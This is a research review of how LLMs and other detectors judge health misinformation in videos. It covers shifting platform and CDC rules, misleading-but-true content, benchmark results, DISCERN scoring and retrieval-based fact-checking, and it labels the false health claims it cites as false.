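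An earlier version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* banned claims that 5G radiation causes COVID-19, that the disease does not exist and that it has a guaranteed cure, but did not list any claim about a laboratory leak. This version is undated, but it includes cancer rules from September 2023 and must predate the March 2025 change.

The later version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* omits all those COVID-19 examples and gives the reduced burden of disease as the reason for retiring the rules. In the log, the reason is instead changing guidance from health authorities. Neither reason implies that the banned claims were true. The 5G claim was still false in 2025, and a detector should keep labelling it false even if YouTube allows it.

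Some of the claims may still violate the later policy, which continues to ban content that contradicts health authorities on treatment and transmission. The garlic video's claim of a cure could break this general rule even without a specific COVID-19 example. A detector that checks videos only against the list of examples would miss such a violation.

YouTube also changed its treatment of creators it had banned. In a 23 September 2025 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, quoted by CBS News, lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, promised an opportunity to rejoin to creators banned for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 and election rules that were no longer in effect.

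According to YouTube's *The latest news we announced in October*, the pilot programme that followed lets eligible creators request a new channel one year after losing the old one. They do not get their subscribers back, and some past violations disqualify them. They may upload old videos that comply with current rules, and YouTube judges appeals by the rules in force at the time of the appeal. A video that helped to get a channel banned in 2021 could therefore be acceptable now, even though its transcript is unchanged.

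Alphabet also said in its letter that the Biden administration had "pressed" the company about certain content. Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, disputed this account in a reply to YouTube's chief executive. He cited interviews with 20 Alphabet employees and argued that none of them had described coercion. He also pointed out that YouTube first banned false claims about COVID-19 vaccines while Donald Trump was president.

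The evidence does not fully resolve the dispute. Officials can pressure a company without coercing it, and several of the quoted employees said only that they did not recall any coercion or pressure. Both letters also come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Proof of pressure would explain why YouTube adopted a rule, but it would not show whether the videos it removed were medically accurate.

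### Federal vaccine guidance since 2025

Changes at the US health department created a harder problem, because many rules and prompts use its guidance as the correct answer. In May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. A 2024 video that accurately reported the old recommendation became out of date, but its claims about the vaccine's safety were just as true as before.

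In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on autism and vaccines. The new text said the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out a link. Kennedy, who had long criticised vaccines, said he had ordered the change. Large studies had repeatedly failed to find a link, and no new study had established one.

The later YouTube policy bans claims that contradict local health authorities on vaccine safety, and it gives the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an example. Before November 2025, the rule and the example agreed in the United States. Now a moderator who follows the CDC page and one who follows YouTube's example could reach different verdicts on a video that says only that a link is possible. The later policy also no longer names the WHO as an authority, as the earlier one did, so moderators can't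 use the WHO's position to settle such a conflict.

The changes had different causes:

| Date | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Facebook stopped removing "man-made" claims | It accepted that the question was open |
| January 2025 | The CIA favoured a research-related origin | New analysis of existing intelligence |
| March 2025 | YouTube logged the end of its separate COVID-19 rules | A change of platform policy |
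| April 2025 | The White House presented a lab leak as the true origin | A change of political leadership |
| November 2025 | The CDC stopped saying plainly that vaccines do not cause autism | A change of political leadership |

None of these changes followed a decisive new finding about the virus or vaccines, so updating old labels to match each new official position would not necessarily have made them more accurate.

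### Old labels and old knowledge

A fine-tuned classifier continues to apply the standards of the people who labelled its training data. Jung and colleagues reused videos from the 2020 Medina Serrano collection and relabelled them under their own rules. They did not publish the number of labels that changed, which would have directly measured how quickly such data becomes outdated.

Old labels can also distort tests of newer models. If a 2026 model treats the lab-leak claim in a video as unresolved, a test with labels from early 2021 might count the answer as an error. A model that had memorised the old rules would score higher.

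LLMs have a related problem, because their knowledge stops at a training cut-off. In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) tested models on EchoMist, a collection of questions, most of which assume a false claim is true. On claims that first appeared in 2025, mostly after the models' cut-offs, most models reinforced the falsehood in more than 70% of their answers and rarely questioned the claim or suggested checking it. They reinforced false claims from before 2024 significantly less often.

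This result suggests that a model without relevant knowledge may accept a claim instead of expressing uncertainty. The evidence about detectors is indirect, because the models were answering questions rather than labelling videos, and newer models have since replaced them. The new and old claims may also have differed in difficulty. Changed guidance poses a slightly different risk, because the model has learned an answer that is now out of date.

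The prompt's wording can make this worse. Jung and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to act as a public health expert but didn't specify a country or date. Their definition of "opposing misinformation" also included videos that endorse health authorities' policies, so a video praising the CDC's new autism page could count as opposing misinformation, no matter how weak the evidence behind the page.

Naming the authority does not fully solve the problem. Suppose two models are used to judge whether a video contradicts CDC guidance. A model relying on training data from 2024 would apply the old page, while one that searches the web would find the new one. They could return opposite labels even if both followed the instruction correctly. Including the guidance and its date in the prompt would at least give them the same standard.

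### Official consensus or dated labels

Following official consensus has practical advantages for platforms. Their moderators cannot review the evidence on every disease, and health authorities employ people who can. A published standard also tells creators the rules in advance and limits moderators' ability to impose their own opinions. Most of the claims on YouTube's old COVID-19 list, such as the one about 5G, were false when the company banned them and remain false. If YouTube had waited for complete certainty, it would have left such claims up during an emergency.

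The approach works less well when authorities disagree, or when one authority changes its position without new evidence. Requiring agreement among several independent bodies would make the standard less sensitive to a change of government in one country, but it would still give no answer about the origin of COVID-19.

Every label could instead have a date and a source, and "unresolved" could be an allowed answer. A record for the claim that the virus was man-made could show that Facebook removed the claim from February to May 2021, which health bodies Facebook consulted, and why it stopped. Researchers could then test a model against a particular month's standard, and moderators could find the labels that need review after a change. Recording the platform's rule separately from the factual verdict would also keep a false claim from being relabeled as acceptable when a ban ends.

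Dates are easy to add, but an "unresolved" label is harder to apply. Annotators need to know when a question is open, and the audit's weaker result with five labels suggests that finer categories may reduce accuracy somewhat. People who profit from doubt could also lobby to have settled questions reclassified. If one official statement were enough, the CDC's new page would make the supposed link between vaccines and autism "unresolved". A stricter rule would apply the label only when independent experts take a disagreement about the evidence seriously, which would include the origin of COVID-19 but not the autism claim.

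## Videos that mislead without a false statement

A video can leave viewers believing something false even when all its statements are true. An "unresolved" label, which is useful when nobody knows whether a claim is true, does not help with such a video. In *RCMN*, a study of misleading public messages, Yi (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the conclusion a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not the message's individual statements are true.

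Speakers can create that gap in several ways. The examples below are invented.

| Technique | What the speaker says | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Selective evidence | "In this trial, people who took garlic had fewer colds." | Other trials found no difference |
| Missing context | "Hundreds of people died within a month of their vaccination." | About as many people of the same age die in any month |
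| Anecdote offered as proof | "I drank garlic water and my fever was gone in two days." | Most fevers pass in a few days anyway |
| Insinuating question | "Why won't drug companies test garlic? Who would lose money?" | Any evidence that companies are hiding a cure |
| Hidden premise | "How many cloves do you need to clear the virus?" | Any evidence that garlic clears the virus |
| Exaggeration of a real finding | "Garlic extract stopped the virus in the lab, so it will work for you." | The experiment used cells in a dish, not people |

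The last two come closest to a false statement. A detector could flag them if it first spelled out the claim the speaker assumes or stretches. In the first three, the speaker's words may be entirely accurate.

Yi labelled 2,216 messages that fact-checkers had investigated between 2019 and 2025, about 14% of which were about health. Among those with an identified technique, 25% relied mainly on an unsupported inference, 23% on exaggeration and 18% on omission or selective presentation. Only 16% relied on fabricated or altered content. Fact-checkers chose these messages, so the shares do not describe everything people see online. An exaggeration may also contain a plainly false number.

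### Most of the patients were vaccinated

Suppose a million people live in a region and 90% of them are vaccinated against COVID-19. Over one winter, the risk of going to hospital with the disease is 1 in 1,000 for unvaccinated people and 1 in 5,000 for vaccinated people.

| Group | People | Risk | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 900,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 180 |
| Unvaccinated | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
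| Everyone | 1,000,000 | | 280 |

A speaker reads out the hospital's figures: "They had 280 COVID patients. Of those, 180 were vaccinated. So most of the patients were vaccinated. What is this vaccine doing?" The numbers are right, and 64% is indeed most of the patients. But vaccination cut each person's risk by 80%:

1 − (1/5,000) / (1/1,000) = 0.8

Without the vaccine, the region would have had 1,000 patients instead of 280. Most of the hospital's patients are vaccinated only because an even larger share of the region's population is vaccinated.

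A sentence-by-sentence checker splits the transcript into claims and compares each with evidence. Here it would find three accurate claims and a question, and pass the video. More evidence about the hospital would not change the result, because the hospital's figures are correct.

To catch the problem, the checker would have to work out what viewers are likely to conclude, namely that the vaccine does not work. It would then need a number that the speaker never mentions, the share of the population that is vaccinated. If the vaccine did nothing, 90% of the patients would be vaccinated, so 64% is evidence that it works. With p as the vaccinated share of patients and v as the vaccinated share of the population, the reduction in risk is

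1 − [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] = 1 − (180 / 100) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.8

With a vaccine this effective, vaccinated people are most of the patients whenever more than 83% of the population is vaccinated. A real calculation should also compare people of similar ages. Older people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to need hospital care, so combining age groups makes a vaccine look less effective than it is.

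The checker could not solve the problem by treating the sentence itself as misinformation, because a true and helpful video could also include it. For example, a doctor might say, "Most of the patients were vaccinated, because nine in ten people here are."

### Vaccine stories that fact-checkers had not flagged

In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much content of this kind affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. According to CIDRAP's news report *Study*, they used surveys to measure how the headlines of 130 vaccine-related stories affected people's intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. Allen (2025) says in a talk about the research, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, that the experiments had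 18,725 participants in total.

The researchers then used the results to predict the impact of 13,206 links about vaccines that circulated on Facebook from January to March 2021, when the site had about 233 million US users. They defined a link's impact as a combination of how many people saw it and how strongly it persuaded them.

A rough calculation shows why exposure mattered so much. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.037 per user. False claims about the vaccine lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying views per user by this effect gives an average drop of 0.056 percentage points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05.

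On Facebook, stories that implied vaccines were harmful but that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive per view than flagged misinformation. However, people viewed them hundreds of millions of times, and many came from mainstream news outlets. They lowered intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, about 46 times the drop from flagged misinformation. Based on an exploratory calculation, as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen these stories.

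One *Chicago Tribune* story, whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", reached more than 50 million users and had over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. The death was real, and the headline accurately reported that officials were investigating it. To judge the vaccine's risk, a reader would also have needed to know how many people had received it and how many of them would have died in those two weeks anyway.

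According to VaccineNation's summary of the paper, the best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. A detector that checks only whether statements are true would miss that implication.

The estimates are limited because they concern intentions to vaccinate rather than actual vaccinations, and a headline in a survey may affect people differently from one in a busy feed. The researchers also extrapolated from 130 headlines to thousands of links. The unflagged group could include careful reporting as well as false stories that nobody had checked, so "unflagged" does not mean "misleading but true." The research covered links on Facebook and did not measure the effect of videos on YouTube or TikTok.

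### Nutrition posts with too little information

Short videos about food raise the same problem. Shine and Minehan (2026) collected 37,364 nutrition posts that 100 influencers with very large followings shared on Instagram and TikTok between March 2024 and March 2025. They assessed a random sample of 1,000 and classed 785 as misinformation. Only 24 of the influencers had verifiable nutrition qualifications.

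The researchers found five themes in the misinformation: fearmongering, healthism (treating health as a personal moral duty), absolutist ideology, insufficient information and product promotion. None of these requires a false statement. Insufficient information is the hardest for a detector to catch because the problem is what the post leaves out.

*Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the posts were videos. Influencers called ingredients "toxic" without citing credible research, or cited old studies, papers without peer review and activists' opinion pieces. They also picked out convenient facts. One promoted apricot seeds as a cancer cure and added that "they" want people to fear what heals. The cure claim is false, and it is dangerous because the seeds contain a lot of cyanide. The remark about "they" can't be checked, but it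 gives viewers a reason to distrust anyone who corrects the cure claim.

The 78.5% figure describes popular nutrition influencers, not health videos in general. It also doesn't show what share of posts contained a false statement, because the themes describe posts already classed as misinformation. A detector that looked only for false claims could therefore disagree with many of these labels without making a factual error. Shine and Minehan judged the posts themselves and did not test a model.

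### False premises inside questions

Several teams have tested whether LLMs notice misleading content, but none of the tests described here showed a model any video. One used text with a news photograph, and the rest used only text.

EchoMist, the collection by Guo and colleagues on which models did so badly with recent claims, has 2,691 questions and messages based on 216 false claims. About 77% of them assume the false claim. For example, one question is how far people should live from 5G towers to avoid the radiation, which assumes that the towers emit harmful radiation. The rest are open questions about whether the claim is true. Of the 2,691 items, 309 came from real conversations with LLMs and 222 from social media, and GPT-4 wrote the other 2,160 to match patterns in the real ones.

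Fifteen models answered, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded each answer from 1 (accepts or reinforces the false claim) to 5 (fully corrects it). On 70 answers, its grades had a correlation of 0.92 with those of two people. OpenAI's o1 did best but reinforced the false premise in 25.8% of its answers, compared with 37.3% for GPT-4 and 57% for Llama 3.1 70B. All the models did much better when asked directly whether the claim was true.

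Lack of knowledge does not fully explain this. In a separate multiple-choice test of the same claims and matching true ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 81.8% correctly. The model often accepted claims that it could identify as false.

A detector has an advantage here because its task is to judge rather than to help. But if it is prompted only to check whether the speaker's statements are true, it may still miss a premise that the speaker never states. A video called "How to detox after your vaccine" might recommend water and sleep without claiming that vaccines leave toxins behind. Asking the model what must be true for the advice to make sense would turn the hidden premise into an explicit claim that can be checked separately.

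Guo and colleagues tested a similar method, "Self-Alert", which had the model classify whether a question contained misinformation, then added a warning before it answered. Self-Alert improved GPT-4's results by 13.4%, and giving it web search results improved them by 15.7%. Even with these methods, more than half of all answers received one of the two lowest grades. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

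### Anecdotes

Guo and colleagues also rewrote each false claim as a personal or emotional story. In one example, an employee tells coworkers that a booster is unnecessary after recovering from COVID-19. Models handled these stories better than hidden premises, perhaps because a story usually makes the claim more visible.

An anecdote is harder to judge when the speaker draws no conclusion. Suppose that 10,000 people with a fever drink garlic water and that 80% of them would have recovered within a week without it. Even if garlic does nothing, 8,000 people can truthfully say that they drank it and got better. The other 2,000 have little reason to make a video. A viewer who watches twenty of these videos learns almost nothing about whether garlic works, but a detector that checks each video separately will find no false statement.

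A detector could separate the experience ("I felt better") from the inference ("it cured me") and check only the inference. If the speaker leaves the inference to the viewer, other parts of the video may supply it, such as a product link or a title that promises a cure. Flagging every anecdote would wrongly flag patients who accurately describe a side effect or a difficult recovery.

### Cherry-picking, fallacies and omissions

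Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Missci*, studied health claims that misuse real research. They started with articles from the fact-checking site Health Feedback and reconstructed 184 arguments, most of them related to COVID-19. Each argument combines one accurate premise with one or more hidden, faulty ones:

accurate premise + faulty premises ⇒ false claim

For example, some people cited a study to argue that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. They were right that chloroquine, a related drug, had reduced infection by a coronavirus. But the study tested it in cells, not people, and against the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. Their argument therefore needs two further premises, that drugs which work in cells also work in patients and that the COVID-19 virus responds to the drug as the SARS virus did.

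The most common fault was leaving out part of the cited study. People cited one paper as evidence that vaccines can damage blood vessels, although it had concluded that vaccination could protect blood vessels.

Glockner and colleagues gave two LLMs the claim, the accurate premise and the relevant detail from the study, and asked them to state the faulty premise and name the fallacy. They describe GPT-4's results as promising but the task as difficult. A detector's task would be harder because it would also have to find the study and the relevant detail. People found the work difficult too, with a single annotator identifying 72.5% of the faulty steps on average. Annotators agreed only moderately on the type of fallacy (an alpha of 0.52).

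Models also struggle when evidence points both ways. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four LLMs on 150 real claims from the AVeriTeC dataset whose correct label was "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The LLMs received the evidence and a prompt that offered this label, described it in detail and gave three examples of it. They still answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim on 21% to 48% of the claims.

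One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Many doctors might accept that as a short answer, but it would wrongly count against a video that discussed only those patients.

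When asked separately whether the evidence was mixed, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong, so asking that question before requesting a verdict might help. But when models broke the task into steps in Xu's tests, many of the errors remained, and the models called some one-sided evidence mixed.

Other researchers have trained models to recognise half-truths, often using ratings from the US fact-checker PolitiFact. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes PolitiFact's "half true" label as covering claims that are partly accurate but omit important details or take things out of context, so the label mixes errors with omissions. The sentence about vaccinated patients might instead be rated "mostly true", which means accurate but in need of clarification, so a model that scores well on half-truths might still miss it.

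In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 news previews, each a headline and a photograph, and examined whether each preview gave a different impression from the full article. Two LLMs labelled the previews by describing what a reader would conclude from the preview alone and then from the whole article. People who checked the 1,000 test previews agreed with more than 94% of the labels.

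| Model | Misleading previews caught | Acceptable previews passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 81% |
| OMGuard (8B, fine-tuned on the task) | 88% | 84% |

The reasoning versions work through a problem in writing before they answer. This helped the small model catch more misleading previews, but it also caused many more false alarms. In the large model, it only added false alarms. OMGuard caught the most misleading previews, but half the test previews were misleading. If only 12% were, about 43% of OMGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 72% for the standard 235B model.

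These models also had the full article, which contained whatever the preview had left out. A health video rarely comes with a document like that. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) and *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describe detectors that look for the missing information in other coverage of the same news. That could work better for a widely reported story than for an influencer's talk about seed oils.

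Yi's August 2026 test shows how much depends on that information. The models received each message and a short description of its setting, but not the evidence or any images. They had to state what a reader would probably conclude and name any misleading technique.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's likely conclusion, fully correct | 91% | 97% |
| Exaggeration (F1) | 0.59 | 0.65 |
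| Unsupported inference (F1) | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Omission or selective presentation (F1) | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Not misleading (F1) | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Both models could nearly always identify the conclusion a message encouraged. They were much worse at detecting that something was missing, which is unsurprising because they hadn't been given the missing facts. In the hospital video, a similar model would probably detect the suggestion that the vaccine doesn't work, but it would need the vaccination rate to show why the suggestion is wrong.

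The scores for "not misleading" are less reliable because only 63 messages clearly belonged to that class. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped prepare the evidence behind the reference labels, although people checked its output.

True statements can mislead a detector as well as a viewer. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions they had answered correctly without help. Adding a true statement that did not apply to the question led them to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time on average. One older model raised that average, but the other five still averaged 21%. A transcript full of accurate but irrelevant facts might have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test transcripts.

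### What the test sets leave out

Most of the video detectors in earlier sections were never properly tested on videos that mislead without a false statement. Wake and colleagues excluded Japanese videos that mainly expressed opinions. Medina Serrano and colleagues left out videos that raised suspicions about the virus without endorsing a conspiracy theory, which is what an insinuating question does. Jung and colleagues grouped videos about the virus's origin with neutral and irrelevant ones.

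Annotators disagree more about what a video implies than about what it says, which is a good reason to exclude videos that mislead without a false statement. But excluding them makes detectors look better than they are. Suppose a third of misleading videos contain no false statement, and a detector catches 30% of those and 90% of the others. Its recall is 70% across all misleading videos, but it would be 90% on a test set that excluded those with no false statement.

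Excluding opinion videos from a test also hides false positives. A detector that reacts to hostile wording might flag "I don't trust this vaccine and I'm not having it," even though the speaker is only stating their own attitude and decision. Researchers cannot measure how often this happens without such videos in the test.

Even datasets built for misleading content have gaps. Li and colleagues kept only previews on which both labelling models agreed, so their test contains few borderline cases. AVeriTeC uses a single label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, so it doesn't separate disagreement within the research from a speaker's selective use of it. That label applied to less than 7% of the training examples, and *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports an F1 near zero for it in every version of one fact-checking system.

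A better test set would keep opinion and insinuation videos and label each one for whether its statements are accurate and, separately, whether the conclusion viewers are likely to draw is supported. Researchers could then report the detector's results on accurate but misleading videos separately.

### Adding context or removing the video

The strongest objection to flagging such videos is that true statements are often what a public debate most needs. The *Chicago Tribune* had good reason to report an unexplained death that officials were investigating. Doctors first noticed the rare blood clots linked to some COVID-19 vaccines in individual patients, and a system that suppressed reports of alarming single cases could have delayed that discovery. Flagging a conclusion the speaker never stated also lets the platform, or its model, decide what the speaker meant.

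The models' mistakes strengthen the objection. The three reasoning models that Li and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 19%, 32% and 40% of acceptable previews. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also reports that weak premise checking makes models worse at answering ordinary questions.

Those who favour acting on misleading content can reply that a flag need not lead to removal. A platform could leave the hospital video up and add a note: "About 90% of people in this region are vaccinated. Per person, unvaccinated people were five times as likely to need hospital care." Viewers would still hear the speaker's figures and could judge the argument for themselves. If the detector flagged the doctor's video by mistake, the same note would only repeat the doctor's point, whereas removal would deprive viewers of an accurate explanation.

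Li and colleagues' system rewrites misleading headlines using at most three additional words. It could not fix some previews because the picture created the false impression, and a written note under a video may fail for the same reason.

Allen argues that platforms should first review content from the people and organisations with the largest followings, while protecting free expression. She also suggests letting users help check and moderate content, which she said in a university news release carried by CIDRAP works surprisingly well. Reviewing the most widely seen videos first would suit this problem because a person could check the detector's proposed note before millions of viewers saw it.

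Adding context only partly answers the objection. A note can be wrong, and even a correct one signals distrust of the speaker. Notes also work best when one specific fact is missing. The platform has no single number to place under "Who would lose money?", and a general warning would tell viewers little except that the platform disapproves. The platform might instead stop recommending the video, but that reduces the speaker's audience without giving anyone the missing information, so it is more like removal than adding context.

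## Grading a video's evidence instead of its truth

Most of the detectors in earlier sections judged a video using what a model had learned in training. One main alternative is to score how well the video supports its advice, for example whether the speaker names sources and mentions risks. The other is to search the medical literature first and give the model the results.

### A questionnaire for health advice

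Researchers who score health videos often use DISCERN, a questionnaire that a British team designed in the 1990s for written information about treatments. It has 15 questions and an overall rating, each scored from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 to 80. Charnock (1998) explains in *The DISCERN Handbook* that a text scores 5 if it fully meets a criterion, 2 to 4 if it partly meets it, and 1 if it does not meet it at all.

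Three invented transcripts show how the scoring works:

- **Chatty:** "I drank garlic water and my COVID was gone in two days. Research shows garlic kills viruses. It gave me heartburn, but you've got to try it."
- **Polished:** "A 2021 trial by Smith and Jones found that garlic water cures COVID-19. The full reference is below. Some people get heartburn, and doctors can't yet predict who will recover fastest."
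- **Brief:** "Paracetamol can bring down a fever from COVID-19."

| Question | Chatty | Polished | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Are the sources clear? | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 8. Does it refer to uncertainty? | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 11. Does it describe the risks of each treatment? | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The polished video gets full marks even though its claim is false, and the accurate clip gets the lowest marks possible. Saying "research shows" earns no credit because it does not identify a source. Mentioning heartburn earns a 5 because question 11 requires only one risk per treatment, even if the speaker leaves out a more serious one.

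Charnock says raters should use the whole questionnaire, so these three scores are only an illustration. The handbook also states that DISCERN cannot measure accuracy, because that would require checking other sources.

### How well LLMs apply it

Khalil, Mohamed and Shoufan tested LLMs as raters in *Evaluating the quality of medical content on YouTube using large language models* (2025). They took medical videos that experts had already scored with DISCERN and had twenty LLMs score them too. They measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which in its weighted form is

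κ = 1 − D / Dᵣ

Here D is the observed disagreement, and Dᵣ is the disagreement expected between two raters who pick scores at random with equal probability. The models' agreement with the experts ranged from a kappa of −1.10 to 0.82. If D is the average squared gap between scores on a five-point scale, Dᵣ is 4. A kappa of −1.10 then means a typical gap of about 2.9 points, much worse than random scoring, and 0.82 means a gap of about 0.85.

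All the models tended to give higher scores than the experts. Agreement tended to be lower on individual questions than on total scores, so a model may give a video a reasonable total and still be wrong about whether the video names its sources. Adding scoring guidelines to the prompt improved agreement. Without them, the prompt doesn't specify whether a phrase like "research shows" counts as a source.

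Newer models still differ widely. *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* (Yaslikaya, Ataş İpek and Erdem Palaz, 2026) compared four LLMs with three oncologists on transcripts of 90 YouTube videos about cancer immunotherapy. A transcript counted as adequate if it reached at least three of four thresholds, for DISCERN, overall quality, ease of understanding and how clearly it told patients what to do.

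| Rater | Mean DISCERN score | Average gap from the oncologists' mean | Inadequate transcripts passed, of 55 | Adequate transcripts failed, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 51.6 | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 5.6 | 7 | 9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 62.5 | 13.6 | 26 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6 | 16.1 | 43 | 3 |

On average, each oncologist differed from the other two by 6.5 points, so ChatGPT-5.5 was within normal expert disagreement. Its scores were averages of three runs, but single runs were off by only 5.2 points. Gemini passed 43 of the 55 inadequate transcripts, so an operator who used it to select patient education would have removed only 12 of them. The prompt described the scoring rules but didn't give the full wording of the questions, and a more detailed prompt might have made Gemini stricter.

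Models may also disagree with experts because the experts watch the video while the models read only a transcript. Arcot, Pondicherry and Chakraborty (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Health Information*, gave ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot the transcripts of 69 TikTok videos about irritable bowel syndrome. The models' DISCERN scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.69 to 0.75 for videos by people without medical backgrounds, but at only about 0.3 for videos by medical creators. Arcot and colleagues suggest that the models struggled with technical language. But the physicians, who had watched the videos, may have given credit for a speaker's credentials, although Charnock tells raters to ignore the author's reputation. The lower correlation is also uncertain because only 26 of the videos were by medical creators.

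Short videos are at a disadvantage whoever rates them. In the immunotherapy study, experts gave longer videos higher DISCERN scores (a correlation of 0.59), probably because the speakers had time to cover more of DISCERN's questions. *Myopia information on TikTok* reports higher scores for videos longer than a minute, and especially for those longer than two.

### The evidence behind doctors' claims

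A video can score well on DISCERN even if its main advice comes only from the speaker's experience. *The Quality of Evidence of and Engagement With Video Medical Claims* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore graded the evidence for the claim itself. People did all the grading, and the study tested no model.

The team collected 309 YouTube videos about cancer and diabetes by doctors, pharmacists and other health professionals, each with at least 10,000 views. Two researchers identified each video's main practical claim. If the speaker cited a source, they checked whether it supported the claim. If the speaker cited no source, they searched for the best supporting evidence.

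| Grade | Best evidence for the claim | Videos | Mean DISCERN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Systematic reviews (which combine the studies on a question) or major guidelines | 61 (20%) | 55.4 |
| B | Randomised trials or large, well-designed observational studies | 45 (15%) | 56.2 |
| C | Limited observational studies or biological reasoning | 10 (3%) | 45.1 |
| D | Anecdotes, or no supporting evidence | 193 (62%) | 49.5 |

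DISCERN scores predicted these grades poorly. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random grade A video would outscore a random grade D video only about 62% of the time. Nearly half of the grade D videos would reach 51 points, the usual threshold for "good".

An evidence grade is not a veracity label either, since a grade D claim may be true but unstudied. The grade reflects only the best evidence supporting a claim, so a speaker who cites the one trial in which garlic prevented colds could get a B even if several other trials found no effect. The grade also does not measure harm, which the pregnancy study labelled separately.

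Videos with weak evidence were not clearly more popular. Median views were about 141,000 for grade A and 166,000 for grade D, and views did not differ significantly among the four grades. After adjusting for topic, channel size, video length and time since upload, Kang and colleagues estimated that grade D videos had 35% more views than grade A videos, with a 95% range from almost no difference to 81% more. This is weak evidence that viewers or YouTube's algorithm favour unsupported claims. The estimate for grade B was higher (41%), though not significant. The 309 videos also came from only 106 creators, and treating videos by the same person as independent can make a result look more certain than it is.

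Researchers have begun building data to automate part of this work. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) labels claims in YouTube videos by the type of evidence the speaker offers and the certainty they express. For example, it separates a statistic about declining testicular function from the remark that the decline is dramatic. These labels describe how a speaker presents a claim, so a detector would still have to look up the evidence.

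### Searching the literature before judging

The Japanese transcript experiment used retrieval to find passages within a video's transcript. A fact-checking system can use the same technique to search outside sources:

1. The system extracts a claim to check.
2. It converts the claim into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of passages from medical papers.
3. It selects passages that are close to the claim but not near-copies of each other.
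4. An LLM receives the claim and the passages, gives a verdict and cites its sources.

A common rule for the third step is maximal marginal relevance, which repeatedly picks the passage d with the highest value of

λ × sim(d, claim) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, passages already chosen)

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings, and λ sets how much relevance counts compared with variety.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking*. They gave GPT-4 access to the abstracts of 126,984 papers on COVID-19 and tested it on two sets of 500 written claims, half of them true. The first set came from social media and news outlets, and GPT-4 wrote the second from the same collection of papers.

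They tried four versions of retrieval. The basic version searches once, and the second combines searches from two embedding models. In the third, "corrective" version, GPT-4 also grades the passages and replaces irrelevant ones with web results. In the fourth, "self-reflective" version, GPT-4 rewords the claim and searches the papers again.

| System | Accuracy, collected claims | False claims accepted, of 250 | True claims rejected, of 250 | Accuracy, GPT-4's claims |
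|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.856 | 24 | 48 | 0.960 |
| Basic retrieval | 0.946 | 7 | 20 | 0.972 |
| Two embedding models | 0.951 | 10 | 14 | 0.978 |
| Corrective | 0.972 | 5 | 9 | 0.978 |
| Self-reflective | 0.973 | 8 | 5 | 0.978 |

The two middle columns are approximate counts calculated from the other published scores. The published recall for GPT-4 alone, 0.894, does not fit its accuracy and F1, which imply 0.81. Without retrieval, GPT-4's most common mistake was to reject true claims, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine is not safe or effective against COVID-19. GPT-4 may have missed the "not" and judged the drug rather than the sentence.

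The improvement on the collected claims is too large to be due to chance, but the highest scores may be slightly too high. Accuracy on 500 claims has to be a multiple of 0.002, so the scores of 0.951 and 0.973 were probably calculated without some of the claims. The system may have answered "I don't know" on those claims, and leaving them out would make the comparison with GPT-4 alone less fair.

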